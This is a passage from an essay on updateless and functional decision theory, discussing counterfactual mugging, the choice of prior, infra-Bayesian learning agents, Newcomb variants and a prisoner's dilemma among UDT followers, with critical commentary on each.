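$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - x$$

and her limit is half a pound. Armstrong then assumes that she can commit her later selves if they share her aims and remember the commitment. She behaves like someone who accepts one or the other of the disputed probabilities, but she needs only the fair coin and a view about how much each of her selves counts.

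The argument depends on those shared aims. For selves who each care only about their own money, Armstrong adds a principle that links the choices of identical agents. He acknowledges that a causal theorist could object to it. Dai came to doubt this kind of solution more generally. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai asks whether apparently rival views about probability are really different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from.

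### Passing by construction

An agent following UDT 1.1 calculates which policy to adopt only once, from the prior, and uses the answer both when planning and when acting. UDT 1.1 therefore can't fail the precommitment test as long as the prior and the agent's aims don't change. The same is true of a theory on which the agent adopts whichever policy comes first alphabetically and sticks to it. Passing the test therefore supports UDT only if there are independent reasons to think that it selects good policies, and which policy it selects depends on the prior.

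A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* shows how much can depend on it by inventing a second predictor, No-mega. It never asks for anything. It predicts whether you would have paid Omega, and gives you 10,000 dollars if you would have refused. Suppose that you will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is the better policy only if

$$4{,}950\,(1 - p) > 10{,}000\,p$$

that is, if $p$ is below about 0.33. Two followers of UDT with different values of $p$ can stand in front of the same Omega and do opposite things, and both will be perfectly consistent.

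Once Omega has appeared, an agent who conditionalises can ignore No-mega, but a follower of UDT can't, because she still counts the possibilities that her observations have excluded. Defenders of UDT reply that for every No-mega there might be another being that rewards people who would pay, and that the two should roughly cancel. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about the prior, and dynamic consistency gives no reason to accept it.

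Meacham considers three ways to specify the initial credences. They could be the credences the agent started life with, but he sees no good reason to give those such authority. They could be the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. He finds this option more attractive, although philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to have the same credences without evidence. Or they could be the credences of an ideal person in her situation. The choice matters for UDT in the same way.

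An agent also has to decide how much mathematics to include in its prior. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi and asks for money if the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may think paying is an excellent policy, but one whose prior already includes it will see that no money was ever available on the other branch. UDT needs a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that an agent could calculate but hasn't, and abramdemski and JoshuaFox report that nobody has properly formalised one.

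A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* worries that a broad prior would contain enough imaginary gods to make the agent obey arbitrary commands. Another commenter answers that ordinary Bayesians face the same danger. If someone starts out fairly sure that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples, no evidence will change her mind, and she won't eat apples. Both agents need a sensible prior, but an ordinary Bayesian can at least dismiss a god whose existence her evidence rules out, while a follower of UDT may still act for the sake of what that god would have given her.

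Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, accepts in her replies to Dai that the prior is subjective. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe that prior favours, and no prior is best in all of them. Dai finds it unsatisfying to leave the prior arbitrary. Kosoy's answer seems right, but it means that two people who both accept UDT may have no shared basis for settling whether to pay.

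### A learning agent that picks policies

Kosoy helped to develop infra-Bayesianism, which lets an agent work with a set of hypotheses and judge each policy by how it does under the worst of them, so it doesn't always have to settle on a single prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. When an observation rules out part of the tree of possible histories, their agent adds the value it expected there to a running constant and keeps counting it. In Nesov's problem, the constant for a policy of paying would be 5,000 dollars after tails. Subtracting the 50 dollars that paying costs on average leaves the original expected value of 4,950 dollars, so the advice is still to pay.

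They tried the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with 10 dollars in the opaque box and 1 in the clear one. It chooses a probability $p$ of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy. The agent's expected reward is

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)\,] + (1 - p)$$

which rises with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls when it is below. In simulation, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues had told it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and EDT gives the same advice at the same threshold. The result confirms that a program can carry out the calculation.

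Their other experiments show that doing without a single prior can make an agent perform worse. Agents chose repeatedly between two gambles, and the one that looked better sometimes hid a catastrophic loss. The infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 9.6 points when nearly all worlds were dangerous, against about 610 for a Bayesian that had started out nearly sure it was safe. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 points and a Bayesian with an accurate prior by only 0.4.

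### Paying when you know you have lost

Even with an agreed prior, many people find it absurd to pay Omega. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying won't bring her the 10,000 dollars. In Newcomb's problem, people who leave the thousand behind usually get the million, whereas people who pay Omega always end up poorer for it. If anyone benefits from the agent's policy, it is a version of her who would have existed if the coin had landed heads.

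The cost can also grow without limit. Suppose Omega comes back every day, always citing the same toss, and says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid her 10,000 dollars a day on the same terms. Each payment was worth making according to her prior, so a follower of UDT pays 36,500 dollars a year, even after she has known for years that the coin landed tails.

Schwarz makes a related complaint about FDT when both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the million, but under FDT this is irrelevant. She must instead consider what the box would contain if FDT had recommended taking both. FDT doesn't recommend that, so she has to reason about something impossible.

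Defenders of paying first point to the case where the coin lands heads. If Omega told you that it would have given you 10,000 dollars, but had worked out that you would have refused to pay on tails, you would certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays. They argue that since heads and tails were equally likely, you should be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. A causal theorist can share the wish and still reject the last step, just as Joyce's Rachel envies Irene's million without thinking that she should have left the thousand.

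A symmetric version of the problem gives them a better argument. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for 100 dollars, and then pays out 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who considers only the outcome she sees always refuses, because paying in that outcome earns her nothing. She therefore gets nothing, while a follower of UDT always pays and gains 9,900 dollars however the coin lands. So an agent can be certain to do worse because she disregards what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. But this doesn't quite justify paying in the original case, because in the symmetric version everyone who pays also receives the 10,000 dollars.

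Meacham has a more general answer to people who ask why an agent should follow her initial credences rather than her current ones. If they mean that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility now, they are assuming the theory he rejects. If they want a reason to accept his theory, he points to its verdicts in particular cases. That is a fair reply about Satan's Apple, where hardly anyone wants Eve expelled, but it is less convincing in Nesov's problem, because the verdict itself is what people find hard to believe.

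Some of Nesov's readers discuss a version with higher stakes. On heads, Omega would have explained how to build a safe superintelligence, but the coin landed tails, so it asks you to murder fifteen people. One reader answers that anyone who seems to receive this request is more likely to have gone mad. Another objects that this avoids the question, and asks what you would do if you were sane. At least one says that he would commit the murders. UDT gives the same answer if the benefit on heads is large enough and the agent objects to killing only because of the deaths themselves.

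### Rewards for the other disposition

In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a demon leaves a million dollars only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. A follower of UDT who one-boxes in the original problem therefore gets only a thousand dollars from the demon. UDT can account for this, because the demon's reward is one of the consequences it considers. If both predictors are perfect, UDT recommends one-boxing in the original problem only if the prior makes that problem at least 1.001 times as likely as the demon.

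A defender who says such demons are rare is therefore making a claim about the prior. If she's right, one-boxing is the better policy, although it will cost her a million dollars if she meets one.

FDT's defenders have also tried to exclude unfair problems. *Functional Decision Theory* says it is unfair to reward people for the procedure they use to decide, but fair to reward them for what they are predicted to do. This distinction doesn't obviously exclude Schwarz's demon, who also responds only to a predicted act. Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem does exclude her, and it would also exclude No-mega.

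In an example from Dai that involves no demon, strangers meet at random to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Nearly all of them follow UDT or timeless decision theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. *Functional Decision Theory* gives payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma between twins that can be used here. Each player gets 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. If 99 per cent of the population follows UDT and cooperates, a follower of UDT averages 990,000 dollars and a follower of CDT averages 991,000. The follower of CDT has no reason to wish that she decided differently, which weakens the argument that CDT recommends its own replacement.

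One reader replies that you always benefit when other people wrongly think your choices are tied to theirs, just as you benefit from being able to cheat when everyone thinks you can't. Kosoy adds that no theory can do best against every opponent. In a game of chicken against a rock, for example, any sensible driver swerves, so the rock wins. Dai isn't satisfied with this, because a rock isn't a decision theory and nobody has to explain why it wouldn't adopt UDT.
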